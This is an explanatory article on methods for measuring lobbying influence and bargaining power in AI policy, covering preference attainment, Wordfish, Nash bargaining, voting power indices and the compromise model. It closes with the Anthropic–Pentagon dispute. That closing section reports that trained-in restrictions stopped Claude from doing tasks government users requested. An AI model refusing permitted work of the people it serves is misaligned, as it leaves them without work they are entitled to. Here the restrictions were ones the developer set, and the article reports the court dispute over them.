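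But part of the gap comes from the formula. A group whose ideal point is the reversion point can never score above zero. If the developers had wanted no testing rule and had killed the bill, their gain would have been $|0-0| - |0-0| = 0$, the same score as a group that achieved nothing. In the EU study, 36% of business actors had the reversion point as their ideal point. Their scores correctly show that new laws rarely pleased them, but these groups may still have had influence, since many of the laws might have been stricter without them.

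The proposal is the better baseline for a researcher who wants to know who changed a bill in the legislature. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used a similar baseline in their study of 15 EU proposals, measuring whether governments' positions moved from the initial position of the ministry in charge towards those of lobby groups. This approach misses any influence that came earlier. If the government had wanted a rule at 95 but proposed 80 because it expected the developers to object, the developers' gain over the proposal leaves out those 15 points. The approach also misses influence through elections, because legislators who already agree with the developers don't need to move.

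Both baselines are substitutes for the outcome without the group, $C$, which nobody can observe. Replacing $B$ with $C$ in the formula gives the group's influence rather than its success. If the legislature would have passed a rule at 70 without the developers' lobbying, the developers' influence was $|20-70| - |20-50| = 20$ points. If a shortage of testers would have forced the legislature down to 50 anyway, their influence was zero. The reversion point is the right baseline for measuring influence only if no law would have passed without the group, and the proposal is right only if it would otherwise have passed unchanged. Neither is likely to be true of a single lobby group.

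Preference attainment usually overestimates influence because it also counts cases where a government did what a group wanted for other reasons. In *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) accept that researchers cannot measure influence directly and have to infer it, for instance by comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

Small changes to the formula can also change the results. Bernhagen and colleagues compared several formulas using simulations and the data on EU proposals. Including a reversion point changed the results, though most ways of including it gave similar findings. However, scores that measured improvement as a fraction correlated at only 0.54 with scores that measured it as a difference. Using squared instead of absolute distances made little difference, with a correlation of 0.97.

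Even so, squaring can change the ranking in a single case. The campaign group and the insurer tie at +50 when influence is measured as a difference. Dividing each actor's gain by its initial distance from the reversion point puts the insurer ahead, at $50/60 \approx 0.83$ against $50/100 = 0.5$. Using squared distances puts the campaign group ahead, at $100^2 - 50^2 = 7{,}500$ against $60^2 - 10^2 = 3{,}500$. So a claim about who did best on one AI law is weak if it depends on the formula.

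### Scoring well without acting

Suppose the insurer never wrote a letter or met a legislator, and the rule ended up at 50 because the developers and the campaign group lobbied in opposite directions. The insurer would still have the shortest distance to the final rule, tie for the largest gain over having no law, and be the only group that gains on both baselines. These measures would make it look like the most successful lobbyist in the case only because its preference lay near the compromise.

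Something similar seems to happen to real groups. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations felt they got more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. Business groups and groups from economically more important sectors felt the same about Covid policy. The paper treats this as a form of structural power. The finding fits that account, but it rests on the leaders' own perceptions, and large organisations may simply be more optimistic.

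Inactivity does not prove that a group lacked influence either. If legislators chose 50 partly because they feared that insurers would refuse to cover developers under a weaker rule, then the insurers' preference affected the outcome, which counts as influence under Nagel's definition. A researcher would have to find out what the legislators were thinking to know whether this happened.

Groups may also misstate what they want. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a study of Italy's professional associations, argues that groups seeking change can exaggerate their demands to get a better compromise, while groups defending the existing situation cannot, because the existing situation is by definition what they want. The study therefore measures influence in numbers only for defenders, and only while a decision is under way. But the developers in the testing case want a rule at 20 and could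 still claim to want no rule.

How much an exaggeration distorts the results depends on the baseline. If the developers claim an ideal point of 0, their gain over the reversion point falls from -10 to -50, so they appear to have lost badly, but their gain over the proposal stays at +30. If the campaign group wants 70 but demands 100, its gain over the proposal falls from -10 to -30, but its gain over the reversion point stays at +50. A researcher who suspects one side of exaggerating can choose the baseline that the exaggeration doesn't affect, but no single baseline works for both sides.

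An average over many issues can also mislead because a group may care about only a few of them. In Dür's example, a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues is still quite influential if those are the only ones it cares about. An AI developer might lose most clauses of a bill and still be content if it won the clause on model release.

### Paired comparisons

Piet Verschuren and Bas Arts proposed a variant that gives each actor a score even when a researcher has only one case. For each pair of actors, the one closer to the final decision scores a point:

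$$
s_{ij} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } |x_i - O| < |x_j - O| \\
\tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } |x_i - O| = |x_j - O| \\
0 & \text{if } |x_i - O| > |x_j - O|
\end{cases}
$$

Dür's article prints the inequalities in reverse, which would give the point to the actor further from the decision. This appears to be a mistake, because Dür and colleagues later cite the same method for the principle that a closer actor is more successful. In the testing case, the insurer is closer to the decision than both other groups and scores 2, the developers are closer than the campaign group and score 1, and the campaign group scores 0. With the inequalities as printed, the campaign group would score 2 and the insurer 0.

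In a second step, the researcher credits an actor with influence only if its success did not come from other causes, such as an alliance with someone more powerful. An insurer that did nothing would normally lose its 2 points, which leaves the developers ranked first. This corrects for luck but depends on the researcher's judgement about each success. The work also grows quickly, because $n$ actors form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The 28 groups active on the busiest issue in the EU study would require 378 comparisons.

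The method also underrates actors with extreme preferences. The campaign group may have moved the outcome from 30 to 50, but it scores zero because it is still further from the outcome than everyone else. When Verschuren and Arts analysed the negotiations on the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored much lower than the EU and Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects that the method produced this ranking.

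None of these distance measures directly shows how much opposing lobbyists reduce each other's success. Egerod and Junk estimate this in three settings using spatial econometrics, a set of statistical techniques for estimating how units affect one another. Their approach comes closer to what counteractive lobbying implies than scoring each group as if it had lobbied alone.

### Estimating positions from text

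Interviewing officials about every group is slow, but many groups publish their demands. Traditionally, people code these documents by hand, dividing each text into statements and sorting them into categories. The program Wordscores partly automates this work by comparing each text with reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows, but such texts rarely exist for lobby groups. Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch developed to study political parties, doesn't need reference texts. It assumes that groups with different positions use words at different rates.

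Klüver (2009) tried all three on the same case and got highly correlated results. Klüver (2009), in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, then describes how to use Wordfish on a larger scale:

1. Collect the comments that groups submitted to a European Commission consultation, along with the Commission's consultation paper and the preamble of its final proposal.
2. Delete passages that have nothing to do with the issue, and any questions that groups copied from the Commission. Copied words would make a group seem closer to the Commission than it is.
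3. Remove numbers, currencies and common words such as "the", and cut the remaining words down to their stems.
4. Count how often each stem occurs in each text, and drop any stem that occurs in 15% of the texts or fewer.
5. Run the program to estimate a position for every text, including the Commission's two documents.
6. Check whether the Commission moved towards each group between the two documents.

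The model behind the fifth step treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts:

$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \exp(\alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j \omega_i)$$

$y_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ appears in text $i$, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is its expected value under the model. $\alpha_i$ accounts for the length of the text, and $\psi_j$ for how common the word is overall. $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the word separates the two sides, and $\omega_i$ is the position of the text.

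If $\psi = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$ for the word "burden", and $\alpha = 0$ for two texts, a text at position +1 should contain the word about $e^{1.8} \approx 6$ times and a text at -1 about $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$ times. The program starts with only the counts and estimates all the unknown values by finding those that make the counts most probable. It does not identify what the resulting scale measures, so the researcher has to decide whether it runs from weak to strict regulation or measures something else.

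Distances on the scale also cannot be compared between consultations, because the program sets the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in each one. Klüver therefore scores success in three other ways: whether the Commission moved towards the group, whether it ended up closer to the group, and by what proportion the distance changed. These scores can differ. If a group's position is 0.5 and the Commission moves from 0 to 1.5, it has moved in the group's direction but overshot, doubling the distance between them from 0.5 to 1. In practice, the three scores correlated at 0.82 or more.

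In Klüver's early results, which covered 15 proposals, 52.4% of the groups that represented a section of society, such as an industry or profession, were successful, against 50.0% of the groups that promoted a cause. Dür and colleagues found that citizen groups do much better than business, but they used a different baseline. Klüver measured change from the Commission's consultation paper to its proposal. Dür and colleagues compared the final law with having no law, and citizen groups often gain from having a law, whatever its details.

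### The dispute over Wordfish

*Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups* (Bunea and Ibenskas, 2015) argues that position papers don't fit the assumptions of Wordfish. Bunea and Ibenskas compared Wordfish with qualitative coding on a consultation about carbon dioxide emissions from cars. The two methods agreed only to a limited extent and gave different answers about which groups had succeeded. Bunea's earlier conference paper, *To Wordfish or Not*, also objects that researchers discard important information and observations, and artificially lengthen short texts to suit the software. Klüver's study left out 145 submissions on the 15 proposals because they weren't in English.

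Removing the numbers is an especially serious problem, as the Italian study also points out. If two developers send almost identical letters on an AI law, but one wants a computing threshold ten times higher, Wordfish will place them almost together, even though the threshold could be the whole dispute.

Klüver (2015), in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research*, replied that none of the objections prevents researchers from using the method successfully. Egerod (2016), in *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations*, tested when it works. Egerod hand-coded 151 documents from three technical consultations on financial regulation, then ran Wordfish repeatedly, removing a few documents each time. The results matched the hand coding best when the groups were similar and the texts were long and numerous. A consultation on AI would often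 not meet the first condition, because chip makers, unions and civil liberties groups write about different things in different styles, and those differences can easily show up in Wordfish's results as disagreement.

Egerod's simulations also showed that errors in the estimates of influence shrink the effects found in later analysis towards zero. A study that uses noisy Wordfish scores could therefore find that the type of group makes no difference even if it does. Klüver's finding of almost equal success may partly reflect this, though it could also be correct.

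By 2025 many researchers had gone back to reading the texts. Berkhout and Wolfes-Wenker (2025), in *Innovative Computational Methods for Interest Group Research*, write that lobbying scholars have often avoided purely quantitative text analysis and instead coded texts by hand or assessed them qualitatively. They suggest newer tools, including language models that classify policy positions. Unlike word counts, these tools can take account of phrasing, and they may handle technical wording better. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, a master's thesis by Loehr (2022), used computer-assisted analysis to study the consultation on the EU's AI Act without depending on interviews with the people involved.

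### What happens when researchers use all three

*Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compares the measures most directly. It uses a survey of organisations that had taken part in consultations on Swiss energy policy, with 312 usable responses. Each organisation rated its own influence on a six-point scale and listed others that it considered influential. The researchers then compared the organisations' consultation answers with 44 items in two bills that parliament had passed.

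The three measures gave very different results. More than half of the organisations appeared on nobody's list, while one appeared on 118. Yet organisations got what they wanted on 61% of the answers that the researchers could score. Self-ratings and reputation agreed modestly with each other. Neither was closely related to preference attainment, although organisations that rated themselves very highly tended to get what they wanted more often than average.

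Organisations with larger political budgets scored higher on two measures of influence and slightly lower on the third. The researchers sorted budgets into seven steps, from under 5,000 to over a million Swiss francs a year. Each step up went with a self-rating 0.23 points higher, about 57% more expected mentions by others, and slightly lower odds of getting a preferred outcome. For a typical organisation that doesn't represent business, the model's estimated success rate is about 68% at the lowest budget and 61% at the highest.

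Money may buy a reputation but not results. Organisations may also spend more when they expect to lose, or the rich ones may take on harder fights. The study can't separate these explanations. The negative result is also fragile, because the link between resources and preference attainment disappeared when the researchers measured resources by the number of political staff instead.

Eighteen of the 44 items came from a climate bill that Swiss voters rejected in a 2021 referendum. An organisation that got its way in that bill counts as successful, even though the law never took effect.

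Because process tracing usually underestimates influence and preference attainment usually overestimates it, Dür recommends combining them. Arts and Verschuren had already designed a procedure of this kind, called EAR, in 1999. It combines the group's own view of its influence (ego), the view of other key players (alter), and the researcher's analysis, which uses process tracing to check both.

In the testing case, the developers might claim they cut the rule from 80 to 50. The campaign group, which has its own reasons to blame them, might agree. But the researcher finds a memo, written before any lobbying, in which the ministry had already cut the rule to 60 for lack of testers. The developers' influence is then $|20-60| - |20-50| = 10$ points rather than 30. The insurer claims no influence and nobody mentions it, so the researcher gives it no credit without finding that legislators had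 worried about insurance.

EAR takes a lot of work, so researchers can apply it to only a few cases. It also has no rule for resolving conflicts among the three sources. If the memo had never surfaced, two interested parties would have agreed on the wrong answer, and a researcher without other evidence might have accepted it.

A more practical combination is to measure preference attainment over many decisions, then trace a smaller number of them in detail. Dür wants the larger sample to consist of randomly chosen issues, as in an American project that covered 98 of them. That project found that money was a weak predictor of success and that business did only slightly better than other groups. For AI policy, the sample would need to include famous bills, obscure rules, and proposals dropped before publication. It would also need to include decisions made outside legislation, though many of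 these methods don't work there. A contract between a developer and a customer, for example, has no consultation and often no public text, so studying it requires models of bargaining and other kinds of evidence.

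## Measuring bargaining power

A party has bargaining power if it can get good terms in an agreement that the other side is free to refuse. Researchers can measure it by starting from what each side would get without a deal (Nash bargaining), the rules on whose consent a decision needs (voting power indices), or how capable each actor is and how much it cares about the issue (the compromise model).

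### Nash bargaining

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two rational parties would divide the gains from a deal that neither can make alone. Nash assumed that they never settle for one deal if another would leave both better off, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that removing options they wouldn't have chosen anyway makes no difference. Only one agreement always fits these assumptions: the one that maximises the product of the two gains, measured from what each party gets if there is no deal. When the parties are dividing money, each gets its outside option plus half of the surplus:

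$$x_f = d_f + \tfrac{1}{2}(V - d_f - d_g)$$

Here $V$ is the total value of the deal, $d_f$ and $d_g$ are the outside options of the firm and the government, and $x_f$ is the firm's share.

Suppose a deal to run an AI model for a government is worth 100, and the outside options are 10 for the firm and 30 for the government. The surplus is 60, so the firm gets $10 + 30 = 40$ and the government gets 60. The product of their gains is $30 \times 30 = 900$, while splitting the 100 evenly would give only $40 \times 20 = 800$. If another customer then offers the firm a contract worth 30, the surplus shrinks to 40 and each side gets 50, so the firm gains 10 without accepting the offer.

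Much of what governments and AI developers exchange, such as early access to a model or a lighter testing duty, has no price. Nash's method can still apply, because it also covers barter. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap a book, a ball, a pen and other goods, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. These numbers don't show who gained more, because each person's scale is arbitrary. Likewise, a researcher who scores a developer's gain and a regulator's gain on separate scales can't tell from the scores which gained more.

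Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well. A later version drops this assumption by giving the firm a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_f = d_f + w(V - d_f - d_g)$$

With the original outside options and $w = 0.25$, the firm gets $10 + 15 = 25$. A researcher can also use the formula to estimate $w$ from an observed split. A 50 to 50 split gives $w = (50 - 10)/60 = 2/3$, which suggests that the firm is a strong bargainer. But if the firm privately had an offer worth 30, then $w = (50 - 30)/40 = 1/2$, and the firm bargained no better than the government. Any mistake about the outside options therefore distorts the estimated weight, so the weight by itself is weak evidence of skill or power.

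### When an outside option matters

The simple formula assumes that an outside option always improves a party's terms. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that it matters only if the party would leave to take it. Suppose both sides earn nothing while they negotiate and are equally patient, so they would split the 100 evenly. An outside option of 10 or 30 is worse than 50, so the firm wouldn't leave for it, and raising the option from 10 to 30 changes nothing. If the firm could get 60 elsewhere, the government would have to give it 60, though the simple formula gives 65. In their experiment, this account predicted behaviour well compared with the conventional method.

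The right version for a negotiation depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models in which parties take turns making offers. In one they settle because delay hurts them, and in the other because the talks might break down. Both lead to Nash's solution, but with different disagreement points. If an election could end the talks, the simple formula should use what each side would get afterwards. If the only pressure to settle is delay, it should use what each side gets while it waits. A developer still earning money under an old contract can therefore hold out longer than one whose contract has expired.

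In the delay model, the weights also reflect the parties' relative patience. A party's weight is the other side's cost of delay divided by the sum of the two costs. If each month of delay costs the firm 10% of the deal's value and the government 5%, the firm's weight is $5/(10+5) = 1/3$.

Later theory makes the role of alternatives less certain. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. If the buyers value the product at 100 and 30, and everyone is very patient, the usual prediction is a price of 50, because the second buyer's valuation is too low to affect the price. Abreu and Manea find that prices anywhere from 50 to 100 are also consistent with rational play. So an AI developer with one rich customer and one poor one might gain nothing from having the poor one, or might gain a lot.

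Bargaining power can affect safety as well as price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that negotiates fees with several competing firms. The firms pay for any accidents, and the provider earns a return on safety work only through higher fees. Suppose that extra safety training costs the provider 4 and is worth 10 to one customer. A provider with a bargaining weight of 0.5 collects half of that value, 5, and does the training, while one with a weight of 0.3 collects 3 and doesn't. If two customers each gain 10, the weaker provider collects 6 and does the training. In Tsoy's model, more bargaining power for the provider never reduces safety investment.

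That result holds for one provider and ordinary errors such as bad advice, since Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. It also depends on modelling choices. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a related model, in which a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm bargain over revenue, and finds that a weak safety minimum can lower safety investment. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model having a simpler cost function and no direct competition or bargaining over fees.

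### Voting power indices

Some decisions need the consent of a fixed set of actors. Suppose a code of practice on AI testing takes effect if the regulator and at least two of three developers (A, B and C) accept it. A power index measures how often each actor's consent would change the outcome.

The Shapley–Shubik index imagines that the actors accept one at a time in a random order, and credits the one whose acceptance brings the code into effect. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, give the formula:

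$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of $n$ actors, and $S$ is any group of $s$ actors that leaves out actor $i$. $v$ is 1 if a group is large enough to bring in the code and 0 otherwise, so the bracket equals 1 only when $i$ is decisive, meaning that the group can bring in the code with $i$ but not without it. Four actors can line up in 24 orders. The regulator is decisive whenever it comes third or fourth, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so it scores 1/2. Developer A is decisive only when it comes third, after the regulator and one other developer. This happens in 4 orders, so A scores 1/6.

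The Banzhaf index ignores the order. It counts the winning groups in which an actor is critical, meaning that the group would fail without it, and divides by the total for all actors:

$$\beta_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The winning groups are the regulator with A and B, with A and C, with B and C, or with all three. The regulator is critical in all four, and each developer is critical in two. Dividing each count by the total, $4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10$, gives the regulator 0.4 and each developer 0.2.

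Now suppose the code is useless without developer A, perhaps because A has most of the users, so the regulator makes A's signature a condition.

| Rule | Index | Regulator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and any two developers | Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| | Banzhaf | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Regulator, A, and either B or C | Shapley–Shubik | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
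| | Banzhaf | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A becomes as powerful as the regulator, and everyone else loses power. The code is also less likely to pass, because only three of the 16 possible combinations of acceptances are now enough, down from four. Petróczy and Csató call the proportion of winning combinations the decisiveness index. The index is 13.2% for the Council of the EU, where a qualified majority needs 15 of 27 member states with 65% of the population.

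The two indices differ because they make different assumptions about how actors form their views. The Banzhaf measure is an actor's chance of being decisive if each actor decides independently and is equally likely to accept or refuse. It is 1/2 for the regulator and 1/4 for each developer, and dividing by the sum of 1.25 gives 0.4 and 0.2. The Shapley–Shubik index is an actor's chance of being decisive if some proposals appeal to everybody and others to nobody. Petróczy and Csató prefer Shapley–Shubik for the EU because member states' views tend to align. The views of developers that face the same code probably align too.

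Shapley–Shubik tends to understate the largest member's influence in bodies with one or two very large members and many small ones. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) therefore uses only Banzhaf to study the International Monetary Fund. An industry body that gave companies votes in proportion to revenue would be similar.

### Actors without a formal say

A campaign group, insurer or union that has no vote on the code scores zero on both indices, however much it affects what the others decide. This is the main limit of power indices when used to study lobbying. Even a vote doesn't guarantee a positive score. Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of the EU's predecessor, but Petróczy and Csató cite a 1976 analysis that found it had no power. The other members had two or four votes each and a decision needed twelve, so Luxembourg's single vote could never complete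 a majority.

The indices also leave out what actors want. Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, point out that standard indices treat every coalition as equally likely. In practice, an actor with extreme views rarely casts the deciding vote. Some theorists reply that a measure of power should ignore preferences, because otherwise it would confuse power with luck. This is reasonable for comparing constitutions, but ignoring preferences makes the indices much less useful for explaining a particular decision.

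The indices also don't reflect what happens if the vote fails. If the regulator could impose a stricter rule by law, a developer's refusal would give it little bargaining power, but its score would stay the same. Many codes are also voluntary, so one company's refusal doesn't stop a code from applying to the companies that accept it. Meta, for example, declined to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but the code still applies to the companies that signed.

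### The compromise model

The compromise model can include actors who have no vote. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, describes it as the best existing model of EU lawmaking, though with large errors. It predicts that the outcome will be the average of the actors' positions, weighted by capability (how much an actor could affect the decision) times salience (how much it cares):

$$O = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,c_i\,s_i}{\sum_i c_i\,s_i}$$

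Here $x_i$ is the position of actor $i$, $c_i$ its capability and $s_i$ its salience. The next example uses the same rule on outside testing and the same scale from 0 to 100, but replaces the insurer with a regulator.

| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Campaign group | 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Regulator | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

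The model predicts an outcome of $(10.8 + 18 + 15)/0.97 \approx 45$. Without the developers, it predicts $(18 + 15)/0.43 \approx 77$. Unlike preference attainment, this method estimates what the outcome would have been if an actor had stayed out. On these numbers, the developers moved the rule about 32 points towards their position. Leaving out the campaign group instead lowers the prediction to about 33, so the group moved the rule about 12 points.

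These estimates are only as accurate as the formula. The model has no penalty for extreme positions, so an actor always gains by exaggerating. If the developers claimed to want 0 instead of 20, the predicted outcome would fall from 45 to 34. In a real negotiation, the other actors might stop taking the developers seriously.

The model also assumes that actors who care more about an issue have more influence over it. If the developers' salience rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the predicted outcome would fall to about 40, closer to what they want. Other theories of bargaining predict the opposite. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that countries with a strong interest in a negotiation have to make larger concessions, and the results of Schneider and colleagues also contradicted the idea that salience brings power. Both effects could be real, because a company puts more staff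 on a rule when it cares about the content but gives way when it badly needs an agreement.

### How well the models have predicted decisions

The best-known test uses 162 disputed issues in 66 EU proposals from before the 2004 enlargement. For each issue, experts placed the 15 member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and said how much each one cared. According to Golub, the compromise model typically missed the outcome by 17 to 27 points when it used Shapley–Shubik scores as capabilities. A plain average of the actors' positions, which ignores their power and how much they cared, did just as well.

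Schneider and colleagues tested several versions of Nash bargaining on the same issues.

| Model | Average error (points) | Exact predictions | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median position (no theory) | 27.2 | 33% | 39% |
| Nash, equal weights | 21.0 | 20% | 43% |
| Nash, weighted by voting power | 25.5 | 36% | 46% |
| Nash, adjusted for limits set by national parliaments | 22.9 | 18% | 39% |
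| Nash, adjusted for salience | 19.5 | 19% | 45% |

Adding voting power produced the most exact predictions but made the average error worse, because the model was far off when it missed, especially when governments were divided into two camps. Models that predict a compromise tend to have a lower average error, because a prediction of 50 on a 100-point scale can never be wrong by more than 50 points. Even the best model was more than 10 points off on over half of the issues, which on a testing rule could be the difference between a real duty and a token one.

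Bueno de Mesquita's *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) reports that a more complex model beat its competitors in most tests on EU data. Golub cautions that Bueno de Mesquita appears to have filled in missing positions with estimates, which makes the results hard to interpret. Schneider and colleagues also filled in missing positions with estimates.

Golub tried to improve the compromise model by searching for better capability scores. Testing every combination of 41 possible scores for 17 actors would have taken the fastest supercomputer nearly 100,000 years, so Golub used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random sets of scores, keeps the ones that predict best, and combines and randomly changes them. The best scores cut the model's average error by 12% to 68%, depending on the legislative procedure.

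The scores are hard to believe. On issues that the Council decided by qualified majority together with the Parliament, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom all came out with no power, while Sweden scored 100. The 68% improvement is based on only 12 issues, fewer than the number of scores the algorithm could adjust. Golub measured the improvement on the same issues that produced the scores, so part of it is probably overfitting. Golub accepts that the model or the data may be at fault.

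None of these tests included a company or a campaign group. The data cover the positions that governments and EU institutions held late in the process, after any lobbying had affected them. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence of how well the models would predict the influence of AI developers.

### Why capability scores bring reputation back in

Lobby groups have no formal votes from which to calculate a capability, so researchers usually have to ask experts how powerful the groups are. This measures attributed influence, so it has the same bias towards famous actors. Experts may also disagree. When researchers asked 15 people to rate the power of EU member states from 0 to 100, the ratings ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 0 to 80 for Austria.

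Disagreement that large can determine the result. In the testing example, the model predicts 45 if the developers' capability is 0.9, about 53 if it is 0.5, and about 70 if it is 0.1. An expert who thinks AI companies are powerful will give them a high score, so the model's estimate that they had a large influence is just the expert's opinion with arithmetic applied. Inferring capabilities from past outcomes avoids relying on experts, but it requires many comparable decisions, and AI policy has few so far.

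### Observable signs of bargaining power

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by looking for facts that affect each side's outside option. Suppose a bank uses an AI model in a deal worth 100 a year. The next-best model would be worth 90 to the bank, but switching would cost it 30, so its outside option is 60. If the developer could earn 10 from other customers, Nash's formula gives the developer 25 and the bank 75. The bank then rebuilds its software to cut the cost of switching to 5, which raises its outside option to 85. The developer's share falls to 12.5, even though the bank hasn't left. Under the theory that outside options matter only when leaving would be profitable, the developer's share also falls, from 40 to 15. When the two theories agree on the direction of a change, a researcher can tell who gained power without knowing which theory is right.

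| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative customers | The share of the developer's revenue that comes from this buyer, and waiting lists for its models | Other customers may pay less or want a different product |
| Switching costs | Time and money to retest, retrain staff and rewrite software; past switches | A buyer may exaggerate the cost to justify staying |
| Dependence on one supplier | The buyer's spending by supplier; whether rivals can do the same task | Several suppliers may resell the same model |
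| Credible threats to leave | A signed contract with a rival, a working backup, an earlier departure | A bluff can work if the other side believes it |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures a buyer's dependence on its suppliers by adding the squares of their shares of its purchases. If a hospital buys 80% of its AI services from one company and 20% from another, the index is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. With five equal suppliers, it is 0.2. But if all five use the same developer's model, the hospital depends entirely on that developer, so the calculation should trace each service back to the model it runs on.

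Dependence seems to weaken a party in some political negotiations. Finke and Bailer found in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union* that pressure from financial markets was particularly relevant at the height of the eurozone crisis, when it weakened the debtor countries' position. But the political scientist Harrison Wagner argued in 1988 that one-sided economic dependence doesn't automatically give the less dependent side political influence. One reason is that a supplier may already have used its advantage. If an AI company already charges a government the most the government will pay, the company has to accept a lower price to get a softer law as well.

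Threats need the most care. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who cannot freely compromise can be stronger than one who can, because its refusal is easier to believe. For example, a developer might say that its published safety policy forbids a use, or a regulator might say that parliament would reject a weaker rule. The EU tests offer little support for this argument: adjusting for the limits set by national parliaments raised the average error from 21.0 to 22.9 points. However, the measure of those limits was crude, and a government can interpret its own constraints generously.

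A threat to leave is most credible when the party would lose little by leaving, which a researcher can often check from accounts, contracts and earlier behaviour. The researcher should also check how the other side could retaliate. A government may be able to damage a company's business with other customers, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This weakens the company's outside option, so the company may accept terms it would previously have refused.

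## Developers' decisions about release and use, and their disputes with governments

Developers decide which AI models to release, who may use them and for what, often without needing a government's agreement. These decisions take effect at once, usually before any law covers the model. Bargaining models describe cases where a company and a government need each other's agreement, so they leave out much of AI policy.

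In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME, in *Inside Anthropic*, that holding back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". The decision kept Claude from the public but had little effect on public access to a powerful chatbot.

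Developers now often choose partial release. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, because it had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI did not need any agency's approval for its list of testers.

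A developer can ban certain uses of its model by contract, but it then relies on the customer's honesty and on the courts. It can also train the model to refuse those uses, which works even if the customer ignores the contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon centred on this second method.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, by Anthropic's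 account, the company then agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department would not accept either restriction.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. These powers are meant for vendors that might compromise government systems, and Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of them.

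Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that Hegseth relied on a different statute for each designation, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "Any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert it |
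| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Federal district court in northern California |
| Early ruling | April 8, 2026: refused to suspend the designation | March 26, 2026: blocked it for the time being |
| Main ruling | September 25, 2026: upheld it, 2-1 | August 27, 2026: struck it down |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the statute did not cover a company that enforced the limits in its contract in good faith, and that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

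The appeals court read the other statute more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's central reason, which was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might fail to engage. The restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

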